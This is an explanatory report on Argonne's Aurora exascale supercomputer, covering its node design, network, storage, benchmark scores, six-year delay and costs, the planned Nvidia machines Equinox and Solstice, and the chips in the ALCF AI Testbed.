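# Argonne's Aurora supercomputer and AI Testbed

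## What is the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, and what kind of machine is Aurora?

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) is a supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory in Lemont, Illinois, near Chicago. The US Department of Energy's Office of Science funds it. It is a user facility, which means outside researchers apply for time on its machines and its staff help them use that time.

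Aurora, the largest of those machines, consists of 10,624 linked computers, or nodes, containing a total of 63,744 GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that carry out thousands of similar calculations at once). Intel led the project, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the cabinets and the network. Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025, though the department had first announced that it would be delivered in 2018. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) lists cosmology, drug discovery, aerospace and nuclear energy among its intended uses. The ALCF also runs the AI Testbed, a much smaller collection of processors that firms such as Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq designed specifically for neural networks.

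### Who gets time on the machines

By the ALCF's rules, any researcher in the world with a large-scale computing problem can apply. There are three routes:

- INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the biggest. Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee manage it jointly, and it takes very large projects from any field.
- ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, after the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme) favours work that serves the Department of Energy's own mission.
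- Director's Discretionary grants are quick awards, mostly for getting a code ready to compete for the other two.

Slides from ALCF (2022) put the shares of computing time at 60 percent for INCITE, 30 for ALCC and 10 for the director. These shares vary, and the 2026–27 call offers ALCC 10 to 30 percent of each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). In 2025 INCITE projects had 29 million node-hours (one node for one hour) and ALCC projects had 14 million, close to the two-to-one split in the slides. Physics accounted for 40 percent of the INCITE hours, biology 17 and materials science 15. Projects are categorized by subject, not method, so these figures don't show how much of the time went to AI.

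INCITE applicants also have to show that they need a machine this big. For the 2025 round, their code had to be able to use a fifth of Aurora, about 2,000 nodes, according to *Aurora* (2025), a paper describing the system by Allen, Anchell and other engineers from Argonne, Intel and HPE. When Aurora entered production on 27 January 2025, it had 34 INCITE projects, plus 13 ALCC projects for the first half-year.

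### What an exaflops is

Supercomputer speed is measured in flops, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflops is 10^15 flops and an exaflops is 10^18. These figures mean little without knowing how many bits each number takes up. Most physical simulation needs 64-bit numbers (FP64), which carry about 16 significant digits, because rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Neural networks work with much less precision, so most AI work needs only 16 bits or fewer per number, and chips can process these smaller numbers many times faster.

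Peak speeds at different numerical precisions differ too much to be compared directly. ALCF's *Supercomputing Resources*, the facility's 2025 inventory, lists a small Nvidia system for AI, Minerva, with a peak of 144 petaflops per node in 4-bit numbers. Mira, the ALCF's flagship in the 2010s, had a peak of only 10 petaflops for the entire machine, but that was in 64-bit numbers (FP64), and one Minerva node could not have done its job.

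The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's supercomputers every June and November, avoids the problem by fixing the precision. Its test, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), has the machine solve a large set of linear equations, Ax = b, in FP64. The machine factors the matrix A into a lower and an upper triangular part (LU factorisation), then finds the unknowns by substitution. With n unknowns this takes roughly (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Aurora's TOP500 entry gives n as 28,773,888, which means about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four hours and twenty minutes at Aurora's official speed of 1.012 exaflops.

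HPL-MxP is a variant of HPL that does the most time-consuming step, the factorisation, in lower precision. Aurora uses 16-bit and 32-bit numbers for this step, which yields only a rough solution. It then computes the difference between Ax and b in FP64, uses the same factors to solve for a correction, and repeats until the answer is about as accurate as one computed entirely in FP64. Vendors often quote HPL-MxP as a measure of AI speed, as in the title of Intel's *Aurora Supercomputer Ranks Fastest for AI* (2024). The benchmark partly resembles neural network training, which also consists largely of multiplying big matrices in 16-bit numbers. But training also requires reading in data and keeping thousands of GPUs in step, and HPL-MxP involves no neural network.

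### From Mira to Polaris

In 2018 the facility had two leadership machines, Mira and Theta (ALCF, 2019). Mira was an IBM Blue Gene/Q with 786,432 processor cores and no GPUs. Theta, a Cray XC40 with Intel processors, had a peak of 11 petaflops, slightly more than Mira's.

The ALCF bought Polaris while it waited for Aurora, and the new machine moved the arithmetic onto GPUs. HPE built it from 560 nodes, each with one AMD processor and four Nvidia A100 GPUs. The ALCF lists Polaris's peak as 34 petaflops, or 44 with the GPUs' matrix units (Nvidia's "tensor cores"). Polaris remains in service, and researchers can apply for time on both it and Aurora through the 2026–27 ALCC call. Aurora's listed peak is 2 exaflops, about 200 times Mira's.

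### Inside an Aurora node

Aurora stands in eight rows of cabinets, weighs 600 tons and covers 10,000 square feet, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Aurora Exascale Supercomputer Officially Deployed for Research*. Each of its 166 cabinets holds 64 nodes.

Each node has two Intel Xeon Max CPUs (general-purpose processors) with 52 cores each, and six Intel GPUs. Intel sells the GPU as the Data Center GPU Max 1550, but it is usually called by its code name, Ponte Vecchio. The GPUs do almost all the arithmetic. When Allen and colleagues timed matrix multiplication in FP64, a GPU reached 29.2 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and a CPU reached 2.9, so the six GPUs supply about 97 percent of a node's capacity. The CPUs mainly hand out work and move data between the GPUs and the network, which is why the designers chose a version with many cores.

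Ponte Vecchio has more than 100 billion transistors spread across many separate pieces of silicon, which Intel arranged in two halves called stacks. Each stack has 64 cores and its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. Each core contains two kinds of arithmetic unit.

Each core has eight vector engines, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Each engine can start two instructions per clock tick, and each instruction does a multiplication and an addition on eight FP64 numbers. That makes 8 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 256 operations per core per tick, and 32,768 for the GPU's 128 cores. At the top clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz, this would come to 52 teraflops, far above the 29.2 in the test. The likely reason is that the clock slows down to keep each GPU within its sustained power limit of 500 watts. The ALCF's official peak of 2 exaflops allows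 for this slowdown, since it amounts to only about 31 teraflops per GPU.

The matrix engines make the chip fast at AI by multiplying blocks of numbers in a single step. They accept a shortened 32-bit format (TF32), two 16-bit formats and small integers, but not FP64. Using them, a GPU reached 213 teraflops in TF32 and about 420 in 16-bit formats, more than 14 times its FP64 speed. Intel could have put FP64 on the matrix engines too, but Allen and colleagues defend leaving it on the vector engines because this benefits a broader range of scientific codes. Indeed, many simulations contain little matrix multiplication.

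Memory limits many real programs more than arithmetic does. A Ponte Vecchio holds 128 gigabytes, and in tests it read and wrote that memory at 2.1 terabytes per second. In the time it takes to fetch one FP64 number, the GPU could perform about 110 operations. A program that performs fewer operations per number leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. Only the first of the GPU's two stacks has a link to the CPU, so data from the second must pass through the first. Software can treat the two stacks as one device, but the AI libraries run best when they treat each stack as a separate device, which makes twelve per node.

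### The network

Each node has eight network cards, and each card carries 200 gigabits per second over HPE's Slingshot 11 network. The cabling follows a pattern called a dragonfly. Each of the 32 switches in a cabinet connects directly to all the others, and two cables connect each pair of compute cabinets. A message between any two nodes therefore needs at most three steps between switches, one within its own cabinet, one to the destination cabinet, and one within that cabinet.

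Aurora's network uses fewer long cables, but nodes have to share them. All the nodes together can send 2.12 petabytes per second into the network, while the links between compute cabinets can carry about 1.38. If every node sent data out of its cabinet at full speed, about a third of the traffic would have to wait. Adaptive routing, which ALCF's *Aurora FactSheet 2024* (2024) lists among the network's features, eases this congestion by steering messages away from busy cables.

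A less obvious weakness is that the network cards connect to the CPUs. Allen and colleagues measured 94.7 gigabytes per second over four cards for data that started in CPU memory and 35.9 for data that started in GPU memory. With one card, the two speeds were almost equal. The shortfall matters most for jobs in which GPUs on different nodes constantly exchange results, such as training a large neural network.

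### Storage, and how much of it users can reach

Aurora's main storage is a flash system called DAOS (Distributed Asynchronous Object Store). It nominally has 1,024 servers with 16 flash drives each. It holds around 220 petabytes, not counting the space reserved for two extra blocks per sixteen blocks of data, which let it rebuild data lost when a drive fails. Its theoretical top speed is 31 terabytes per second, compared with a peak of about 0.65 terabytes per second for Flare, the conventional disk system that also serves Aurora.

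Aurora's DAOS storage system took first place in November 2023 on the IO500 list, which ranks storage systems by a score that combines raw bandwidth with the speed of operations such as creating and finding files. It later lost the lead to ParaStor F9000, a system from the Chinese company Sugon, and regained it in September 2026 when the IO500 committee removed ParaStor from the list. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned Chinese supercomputer maker stripped of IO500 benchmark crown* attributes the removal to a failure to meet the reproducibility requirement. The Russian site ServerNews, in *Китайскую СХД выписали из лидеров IO500* (2026), adds that the committee could find no reliable information that anyone had deployed the system, which may not exist as a commercial product.

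The record is a poor guide to what Aurora users get, though, because the winning entry ran on more servers than were open to them. It used 660, while Kevin Harms of the ALCF told a meeting of DAOS users in 2026 that 377 were open to users, or 37 percent of the full system. The plan is to open 800 eventually and keep 200 for tests by Argonne and HPE. The ALCF's 2025 inventory lists DAOS as "Preproduction" and its speed of 25 terabytes per second as "not validated".

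### How fast Aurora has run

Aurora's HPL score is 1.012 exaflops, from a run on 9,234 nodes, 87 percent of the machine. The score has not changed since May 2024. It works out to about 110 teraflops per node. A single node running HPL alone reaches 145 teraflops, so each node was about a quarter slower in the 9,234-node run.

Allen and colleagues report a scaling efficiency of 78.84 percent, which they define as achieved performance per node divided by "expected peak performance per node". This implies an expected peak of about 139 teraflops, compared with 145 in the single-node run. The reported efficiency is therefore slightly higher than it would be if measured against that run.

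Aurora reached 11.64 exaflops on HPL-MxP with 9,500 nodes, which put it first on that list in November 2024. This is 11.5 times its HPL result, and nearly all of the gain comes from the matrix engines. The HPL-MxP result equals about 204 teraflops per GPU, half of what the same chip reaches when it does nothing but multiply 16-bit matrices.

Aurora does much worse on a third benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), which solves equations in which most of the entries are zero, as they are in many engineering simulations. HPCG does little arithmetic on each number, so memory speed determines the result. Aurora scored 5.61 petaflops, around half a percent of its HPL speed, and ranked sixth in June 2026, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The score is low partly because the run used only 4,096 nodes.

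For users, the application tests are probably more informative than any of these. The target was a fiftyfold gain over a notional 20-petaflops machine, which represented the leading American supercomputers of the early 2010s. Nine of the eleven test programs met it. The cosmology code HACC ran 54 times as fast and the language model BERT 70 times. Candle Pilot Uno, a deep-learning workload, reached 130 times, but it ran 48 independent copies on every node, which avoids most of the communication that slows a single large job. The two that missed were Nekbone, a fluid-dynamics kernel limited by memory bandwidth, at 22 times, and the image classifier ResNet-50, at 42 times.

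### Power and rank

Aurora drew 38.7 megawatts for its HPL score. At the design limit of 4 kilowatts per node, 9,234 nodes would take 36.9 megawatts, so the figure looks like the consumption of the nodes in the run plus their network, and not of the idle remainder. Dividing speed by power, with the figures from TOP500 (2026), gives this comparison with the two American machines above it, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Frontier at Oak Ridge:

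| Machine | HPL speed (petaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 38.7 | 26.2 |

Aurora uses more than twice as much electricity per FP64 operation as Frontier or El Capitan. With El Capitan's efficiency, it could have achieved the same benchmark score on under 17 megawatts. Age does not explain the gap, because Frontier is older than Aurora and passed one exaflops in 2022. Frontier and El Capitan both use AMD GPUs.

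Aurora is fourth in the November 2026 TOP500, the same place as in June. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists it behind LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with 2.198 exaflops, and then El Capitan and Frontier. If all 10,624 of Aurora's nodes had matched the pace of the 9,234 used in its run, it would have scored about 1.16 exaflops, still short of Frontier. Aurora is ahead of LineShine in low precision. LineShine, which has no GPUs, joined the HPL-MxP list in June 2026 in fourth place with 7.92 exaflops, about two thirds of Aurora's score.

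## Why did Aurora arrive six years late, and what did the delay cost?

In April 2015 the Department of Energy announced a supercomputer named Aurora, to be delivered at the end of 2018 and built on an Intel chip that never reached the market. The Aurora that opened in January 2025 shares little with that design except its name and main contractor. Of the 73 months between the planned delivery and the opening, about 27 went to replacing the cancelled chip, another 27 to problems manufacturing its replacement, and the last 19 to getting the installed machine to work.

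"Six years late" is slightly unfair, because it compares the promised delivery date with the start of production. Delivery slipped by about four and a half years, to June 2023. Any machine this size needs months of tuning after delivery, and the department's 2017 plan allowed about a year for it.

### The 2015 contract

The first Aurora was to have a peak of 180 petaflops and cost about $200 million, according to the trade site The Next Platform. Intel planned to use 50,000 processors code-named Knights Hill, from its Xeon Phi line, which put many small cores on one chip. Intel would also supply the Omni-Path network, and Cray would build the system as a subcontractor. The deal included an option to expand the machine to 125,000 nodes and 450 petaflops.

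Argonne already knew this kind of computer, since Mira also got its speed from many modest processors. Al Gara had been the chief architect of both Mira's Blue Gene processors and Intel's Knights chips.

The department also wanted a design without GPUs so that it wouldn't depend on a single approach. The other two machines it ordered in the same round of purchases, Summit for Oak Ridge and Sierra for Lawrence Livermore, used IBM processors and Nvidia GPUs.

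### The first slip: Knights Hill

In September 2017 department officials told an advisory committee that they were rewriting the contract. Aurora would now exceed one exaflops, arrive in the first quarter of 2021 and pass acceptance in early 2022. Feldman (2017), in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System*, called Knights Hill "the prime suspect" for the change. Intel planned to make the chip with its new 10-nanometre manufacturing process, which fits more transistors onto the same area of silicon but was running years late. Feldman offered two other possible causes: Intel had moved its attention to AI chips, or the new version of Omni-Path had run into problems. All three were guesses, since Intel had said little about Knights Hill.

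The design also had problems that delivering the chip on time would not have solved. The Next Platform (2023) lists the difficulty of coordinating work across 50,000 nodes and of running AI programs on them. It dates the end of the original design to March 2018 and the end of Knights Hill to July 2018, but the decision to replace the machine must have come earlier, given what the officials told the committee in September 2017.

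A departmental review of the new plan praised its "many novel technology choices" and found "a credible path to success". Feldman was almost certain that the new machine would not pair CPUs with GPUs. But the design revealed in March 2019 did pair them, using GPUs from Intel. A year earlier, Intel had not announced that it would make GPUs for data centres. The price was now $500 million.

### The second slip: Ponte Vecchio

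Ponte Vecchio, the new GPU, was to be the first product of Intel's next manufacturing process, at 7 nanometres. In July 2020 Intel's chief executive, Robert Swan, said this process was a year behind because it yielded too few working chips. He expected the GPU in late 2021 or early 2022, too late for Aurora's planned installation in mid-2021. The news cut Intel's market value by close to $50 billion, according to the Deccan Herald.

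Paul Dabbar, the department's under secretary for science, then confirmed that Aurora was behind schedule and that Frontier would come first. Data Center Dynamics reported that he was looking at "different options" but had "a good degree of confidence" that Aurora would follow not too long after Frontier. Frontier passed one exaflops in 2022, and Aurora did so in May 2024.

Intel responded by arranging for a competitor, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make Ponte Vecchio's compute tiles alongside Intel's own factories. Compute tiles are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The change led Intel to make a new promise in 2021. Pat Gelsinger, who had succeeded Swan, said that Ponte Vecchio was "outperforming the original contractual milestones" and that Aurora would therefore exceed two exaflops at peak, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel Ups Aurora's Performance to 2 ExaFLOPS, Engages in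 ZettaFLOPS Race* recounts.

Aurora reached two exaflops at peak with more nodes and slower GPUs than planned. In October 2021, the plan was for just over 9,000 nodes, with each GPU rated at 45 teraflops in FP64, for a total of about 2.4 exaflops. The GPUs in the finished machine are rated at only 31.5 teraflops, so 9,000 nodes would have provided 1.7 exaflops. Intel installed 10,624 nodes, which brought the total to 2.007 exaflops. The Next Platform concluded that Intel had kept adding nodes until the machine passed two exaflops.

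Meanwhile delivery slipped again, into 2023. The CPUs were late by then as well as the GPUs.

### The third slip: making 10,624 nodes work together

In May 2023, The Next Platform expected Aurora to top that November's TOP500 list with 1.31 to 1.41 exaflops. Technicians installed the last node in June. In November, Aurora came second with 585.34 petaflops, from a run that used half the machine.

Shortly before that run, Ti Leggett, the ALCF's deputy project director, told insideHPC that some connections between nodes still had faults, and that the team was enlarging its benchmark runs in stages, sometimes "two steps forward one step back". Manoher Bommena, an Intel vice president, told the site that the chips had passed their tests individually and in single nodes. Bommena said the new faults appeared only at larger scale, and that updates to software and firmware (the low-level code stored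 in the hardware) had so far fixed them.

By May 2024, Aurora had reached 1.012 exaflops on 87 percent of its nodes, but Intel acknowledged that it was still dealing with hardware failures, cooling malfunctions, power supply problems, an unstable network, software bugs and operators' mistakes. Tom's Hardware reported Intel's statement in *Intel-powered Aurora supercomputer fails to dethrone AMD-powered Frontier on Top500 list, again*. In the same article, an Argonne representative says that the contract set a performance target "faster than Frontier", which then scored 1.206 exaflops. Aurora's published score has not changed since. The department accepted the machine anyway, and it is unclear whether it waived the target or Aurora met it in an unpublished run.

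Susan Coghlan, who directed the project for the ALCF, attributed the difficulty to "entirely new technologies at an unprecedented scale" in a statement insideHPC published when Aurora opened. Frontier had more than 9,000 nodes in similar HPE cabinets, so the scale was not really unprecedented. What was new was mostly Intel's share of the work. No one had run Intel's GPUs on HPE's Slingshot network before, and Intel had not led a project of this class for a long time.

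### What the public paid and what Intel lost

In 2021 Intel's federal contracting arm wrote off $300 million on Aurora. Intel avoided explaining the charge, but The Next Platform subtracted it from the $500 million price and suggested that Argonne might have got its exascale machine for the original $200 million, "if this is indeed what happened".

Subtracting Intel's $300 million write-off from the $500 million contract price suggests that the public paid about $200 million, but it doesn't prove it, because Intel could have lost the $300 million in more than one way. Intel might have cut the price to compensate for the delays, in which case the public did pay about $200 million. Or it might have spent $300 million more than it expected, on extra nodes and outside manufacturing for example, while the department paid the full price of about $500 million. The often-repeated $500 million is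 therefore best read as the contract price and not as the final bill.

Some public costs may be missing from both figures. The 2017 plan included a separate two-year contract for department-funded research and development on the hardware and system software, and it is unclear whether the $500 million includes it. Hundreds of people from Argonne, Intel and HPE also spent many months on the repairs, and public money paid for Argonne's share of that work.

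The Next Platform estimated in 2023, before either machine had a benchmark score, that even at the full price Argonne paid about as much per peak exaflops for Aurora as Lawrence Livermore did for El Capitan. El Capitan has since scored 79 percent higher than Aurora on HPL, and it uses less electricity.

### The computing time that researchers lost

How much the delay hurt science depends on which of the department's promises is used as the baseline. The 180-petaflops machine in the 2015 contract, running from the end of 2018 to January 2025, would have supplied about 1,100 petaflops-years at peak (a petaflops-year is a year's work at one petaflops). Aurora can supply as much in six and a half months. The usual defence of the project, that researchers waited but got a machine eleven times as powerful, therefore holds up well against that contract. The machine is also better suited to AI, which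 hardly figured in the original design.

The defence is much weaker when Aurora is judged against the later contract. The Next Platform describes that contract as being for a machine with more than one exaflops of sustained FP64 speed, and the department expected to accept it in early 2022. Aurora's HPL score only just exceeds one exaflops. By that measure, researchers got almost exactly what the department had promised, three years late, with no extra speed to make up for the delay.

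Computing time is also worth more when a project needs it, which raw totals don't show. A doctoral student with a simulation to run in 2020 gained nothing from a faster machine in 2025. In the meantime, the ALCF's users had Theta and then Polaris, which the facility bought for use until Aurora arrived. Not counting its matrix units, Polaris has less than a fifth of the peak speed that the first Aurora would have had in 2018.

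Polaris let researchers adapt their programs to GPUs, but this only partly prepared them for Aurora, because Polaris has Nvidia GPUs and Aurora has Intel's. Code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, has to be converted before it will run on Intel's GPUs. Aurora's users mostly write their GPU code in SYCL or OpenMP.

Two other things reduced the loss. INCITE also awards time at Oak Ridge, so the largest projects could apply to use Summit and later Frontier. Selected teams also ran their codes on Aurora during installation, partly to stress-test the hardware, well before it opened to everyone else.

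### The bet on Intel

After Intel failed to deliver the first Aurora, the Department of Energy gave it a bigger contract for a machine that relied on a GPU Intel had not yet built. Intel was to supply the CPUs, the GPUs and much of the software, so when the GPU was late there was no ready substitute. The Next Platform wrote that Argonne had "been burned three times", once by IBM, which did not develop a successor to Blue Gene, and twice by Intel.

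Rick Stevens, the Argonne associate director responsible for computing, had defended the choice in 2019, arguing that pushing computing forward meant taking risks on new technology such as Ponte Vecchio. The Department of Energy had its own reason to take such risks on at least one machine, because it likes to keep two or three different designs under development at a time. It chose AMD for Frontier and El Capitan.

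Because the department had ordered from different suppliers, it had an exascale machine in 2022, while Argonne was still waiting for Aurora. The strategy did not establish Intel as a lasting third supplier. By the middle of 2023 Intel had cancelled Rialto Bridge, the GPU that was to follow Ponte Vecchio, and postponed its combined CPU-GPU chip until after 2025. It had also redesigned the next GPU, Falcon Shores, to use technology from Gaudi, its separate line of AI chips. Researchers who had tuned their programs closely to Ponte Vecchio therefore had no direct successor to move them to.

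### American chips and the race with China

The department had also hoped that a machine full of American-made chips would help it compete with China. Intel had pledged to make three kinds of chip for Aurora in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico. In July 2020, Intel first said it might use outside factories. "That is part of the story they were trying to sell," Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who tracks the world's supercomputers, told the Deccan Herald the next month. "Now they stumbled."

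Intel's failure to keep that pledge damaged the policy, but the department had no alternative made entirely in the United States. AMD planned to have TSMC make its chips for Frontier and El Capitan, so Frontier, the country's first exascale machine, also relied on Taiwan.

As for prestige, the United States would have passed one exaflops about a year earlier if Aurora had been delivered on time in 2021. Dongarra predicted in 2020 that China would get there first. The TOP500 list doesn't show whether it did, because it ranks only machines whose owners submit a result. China's present lead on the list has little to do with Aurora's troubles. Tuning could not have kept Aurora ahead of China's LineShine, whose HPL score is higher than Aurora's theoretical peak.

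### Equinox and Solstice

Argonne's next large machines will use Nvidia GPUs. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy, Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle announced two of them, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), Oracle would also give researchers immediate access to other Nvidia systems. The announcement doesn't link the choice of supplier to Aurora's delays, though Intel had cancelled Ponte Vecchio's planned successor more than two years earlier.

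Equinox is probably not yet open to users. NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026, and the department said only 2026, but NVIDIA was still setting it up in May 2026, according to the company's *Powering the Next American Century*. Two undated web pages describe an even earlier stage. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists Equinox as in planning, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* lists it as in early development. The best evidence is more recent but indirect. On 20 November 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Lux, at Oak Ridge, as the first live supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for applying AI to science. Equinox belongs to the same programme, so it had presumably not started by then.

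It is harder to tell who is paying for Solstice. The department's announcement gives no price. It describes a new model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", which suggests that the companies will put in money and get some of the machine's time in return, but it doesn't say how either will be divided. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood also found it unclear who was paying, and thinks Oracle may run Equinox as a section of its own cloud inside Argonne's building.

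This arrangement would be very different from Aurora's. Companies that invest their own money would carry more of the risk if the chips were late. But outside researchers can apply for time on Aurora under published rules, and it is not yet clear how much of Solstice will be open to them on similar terms.

Solstice will be on the Argonne campus. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives its power as 200 megawatts, about five times what Aurora drew in its benchmark run. The October 2025 announcement gave no completion date, and the specification has already changed. By May 2026 Nvidia was saying that Solstice would use Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

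The advertised speed rose with the new chips. In October 2025 it was 2,200 exaflops for both machines together, or 20 petaflops per GPU. In May 2026 Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, gave a figure of 5,000 exaflops for Solstice alone, or 50 petaflops per GPU. Buck didn't state the precision, but it is almost certainly 4-bit, a format that can represent only sixteen values. Minerva's 4-bit peak is 144 petaflops per node, or 18 petaflops per GPU if each node has the usual eight, which is close to the October figure. A Ponte Vecchio GPU reaches about 0.42 petaflops in 16-bit and 0.03 in FP64.

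Buck added that 5,000 exaflops was five times the whole TOP500 list combined, which would put the list's total at 1,000 exaflops. The list's HPL scores can't add up to that much. By TOP500's figures, the top five machines in June 2026 had a combined 7.4 exaflops, and the fifth had 1.000. Even if the other 495 had all matched the fifth, the total would have been about 502. Either Buck was counting those machines in a lower precision too, or the comparison was wrong.

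## How do the chips in the AI Testbed differ from GPUs, and where are they better?

Aurora, Polaris and the planned Nvidia machines all rely on GPUs. The ALCF started the AI Testbed in 2020 to try out alternatives, and says the goal is to learn how to combine them with present and future supercomputers. HPCwire's *Argonne’s ALCF Launches Its AI Testbed, Details Systems* describes the testbed as well suited to the large volumes of data from telescopes, particle accelerators and light sources (machines that produce intense X-rays).

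In Argonne's tests these chips have often beaten Nvidia's A100, the GPU in Polaris, sometimes by a wide margin. But the A100 came out in 2020, and in the training tests it ran at less than a tenth of its peak speed. The chips are most likely to keep an advantage over current GPUs on jobs too small to use a GPU's full capacity.

### What is installed and who can use it

In August 2026 the testbed had four Cerebras CS-3 systems, 72 Groq chips, 64 Graphcore chips, 64 Tenstorrent cards and a SambaNova cluster called Metis, according to *ALCF AI Testbed* (Sastry and Emani, 2026). Metis had four nodes with 16 SN40L chips each, and the ALCF was adding two more.

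*A Comprehensive Performance Study of Large Language Models on Novel AI Accelerators* (Emani, Foreman and colleagues at Argonne, 2023) used an earlier line-up of two Cerebras CS-2s, 64 SambaNova SN30 chips, the same Graphcore system and Intel's Habana Gaudi2. The CS-3 has since replaced the CS-2. The SN30 and Gaudi2 have probably been retired, since neither is on the August 2026 list. The list in *ALCF AI Testbeds* (Emani and Sastry, 2025) still included the SN30 but not Gaudi2.

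Researchers get time on most of the systems through Director's Discretionary grants or the NAIRR Pilot, a national programme that gives American researchers access to AI resources. Users reach Metis through an online service, so they don't need a grant. Only Argonne staff can use the Tenstorrent Wormhole cards for now. Tenstorrent (2026) has already put systems with its newer Blackhole chips on general sale.

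### The problem the designs share

As with Aurora's GPUs, memory speed often limits an A100's performance. At its peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it could do about 390 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from its main memory. GPUs also usually run a neural network one operation at a time and write each result back to memory before starting the next.

This slows text generation most. For every new token (a word or part of a word), a language model has to read nearly all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, has about 13.5 gigabytes of them. An A100 needs at least 8.4 milliseconds to read that much, however fast it does arithmetic. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) measured 11.9 to 13.6 milliseconds per token in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*.

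Most of the testbed's chips have far more on-chip memory than GPUs, right beside the arithmetic units. This memory is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so its capacity is limited. Several of the chips also use dataflow, in which software assigns each step of the neural network to a different part of the chip, and results pass directly from one part to the next.

| Chip | Number at the ALCF | On-chip memory per chip | Other memory | Main number formats |
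|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-2 | 2, since replaced | 40 GB | Separate weight store | 32- and 16-bit |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 4 | 44 GB | Separate weight store | 16-bit |
| SambaNova SN30 | 64, probably retired | 640 MB | 1 TB | 32- and 16-bit, 8-bit integers |
| SambaNova SN40L | 64, growing to 96 | 520 MB | 64 GB fast, 1.5 TB slower | 16-bit |
| Graphcore Bow | 64 | 900 MB | 32 GB | 32- and 16-bit |
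| Groq | 72 | 230 MB | None | 16-bit, 8-bit integers |
| Habana Gaudi2 | 8, probably retired | 48 MB | 96 GB | 32-, 16- and 8-bit |
| Nvidia A100, for comparison | 2,240 in Polaris | 40 MB shared cache | 40 GB | 64-, 32- and 16-bit |

None of the accelerators is listed as supporting FP64, so they could not take over most of Aurora's simulations. Their peak speeds are hard to compare. ALCF lists the CS-3's 16-bit peak as 125 petaflops, while Emani and Sastry list it as "more than" 5.78 petaflops, a figure Argonne's slides had also used for the CS-2. The CS-3 has only 6 percent more cores than the CS-2, so the larger figure probably includes multiplications by zero, which the chip can skip.

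### How each chip works

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole as a single chip. The chip in its CS-2 system covers 46,225 square millimetres, 56 times the area of an A100, and holds 850,000 small cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory that it can read in one clock cycle. The cores form a grid, pass data to their neighbours and start work when data arrive. The CS-3 has 900,000 cores. Large models don't fit on the wafer, so a separate store called MemoryX sends the weights one layer at a time, and a network called SwarmX copies them to every wafer and combines the results. Users don't have to divide up the model themselves.

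In SambaNova's chips, switches connect small arithmetic units and small blocks of memory. Before a run, the compiler (the software that translates a program for the chip) sets the switches to form the units into a pipeline that matches the neural network. Pipelines take time to fill and empty, so they work best on large batches. The SN30 has 1,280 arithmetic units and a terabyte of attached memory per chip. The SN40L adds a middle layer of fast memory, and it can hold many models at once and switch between them in as little as 2 milliseconds.

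A Graphcore chip has 1,472 cores, each with around 0.6 megabytes of its own memory and able to run a different program. The cores compute using only their own data, wait for the slowest to finish, exchange results, and begin again. The chip suits irregular work better than a GPU does, because a GPU is fastest when neighbouring units all do the same thing.

Groq removes almost everything unpredictable from how its chips run a program. The chips have no caches, which in other processors hold the data a program is likely to need next. The compiler decides in advance when every instruction will run and where every number will be, even for messages between chips. The timing is therefore the same on every run, but a compiled program can't adapt to a different amount of work.

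Gaudi2 is the closest to a GPU. It has two large engines for matrix multiplication and 24 programmable cores for everything else, and the two kinds of unit can work at the same time. Its networking is unusual because each chip has 24 built-in Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second. Together they provide 2,400 gigabits per second, compared with 1,600 for a whole Aurora node.

### Training tests

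Emani and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), on web text in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The updated results below come from Emani's training slides in *ALCF AI Accelerators*. Emani gives no unit for speed, but sequences per second fits the study's other measurements of the CS-2.

| System | Chips | Sequences per second | Speed per chip (A100 = 1) |
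|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 64 | 193 | 1 |
| Habana Gaudi2 | 16 | 170 | 3.5 |
| SambaNova SN30 | 16 | 212 | 4.4 |
| Graphcore Bow | 16 | 266 | 5.5 |
| Cerebras CS-2 | 2 | 320 | 53 |

The A100 results are a weak baseline. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so each A100 was doing about 28 trillion operations per second, 9 percent of its peak. Emani notes that the A100 runs were "out-of-box runs with no additional optimizations", whereas the accelerator vendors' staff helped with the study. Well-tuned training on A100s commonly reaches 40 percent of peak or more. At that rate the GPUs would have eliminated the leads of Gaudi2 and the SN30, and most of Graphcore's. The CS-2, which uses as much silicon as 56 A100s, would still have been as fast as about 12 of them.

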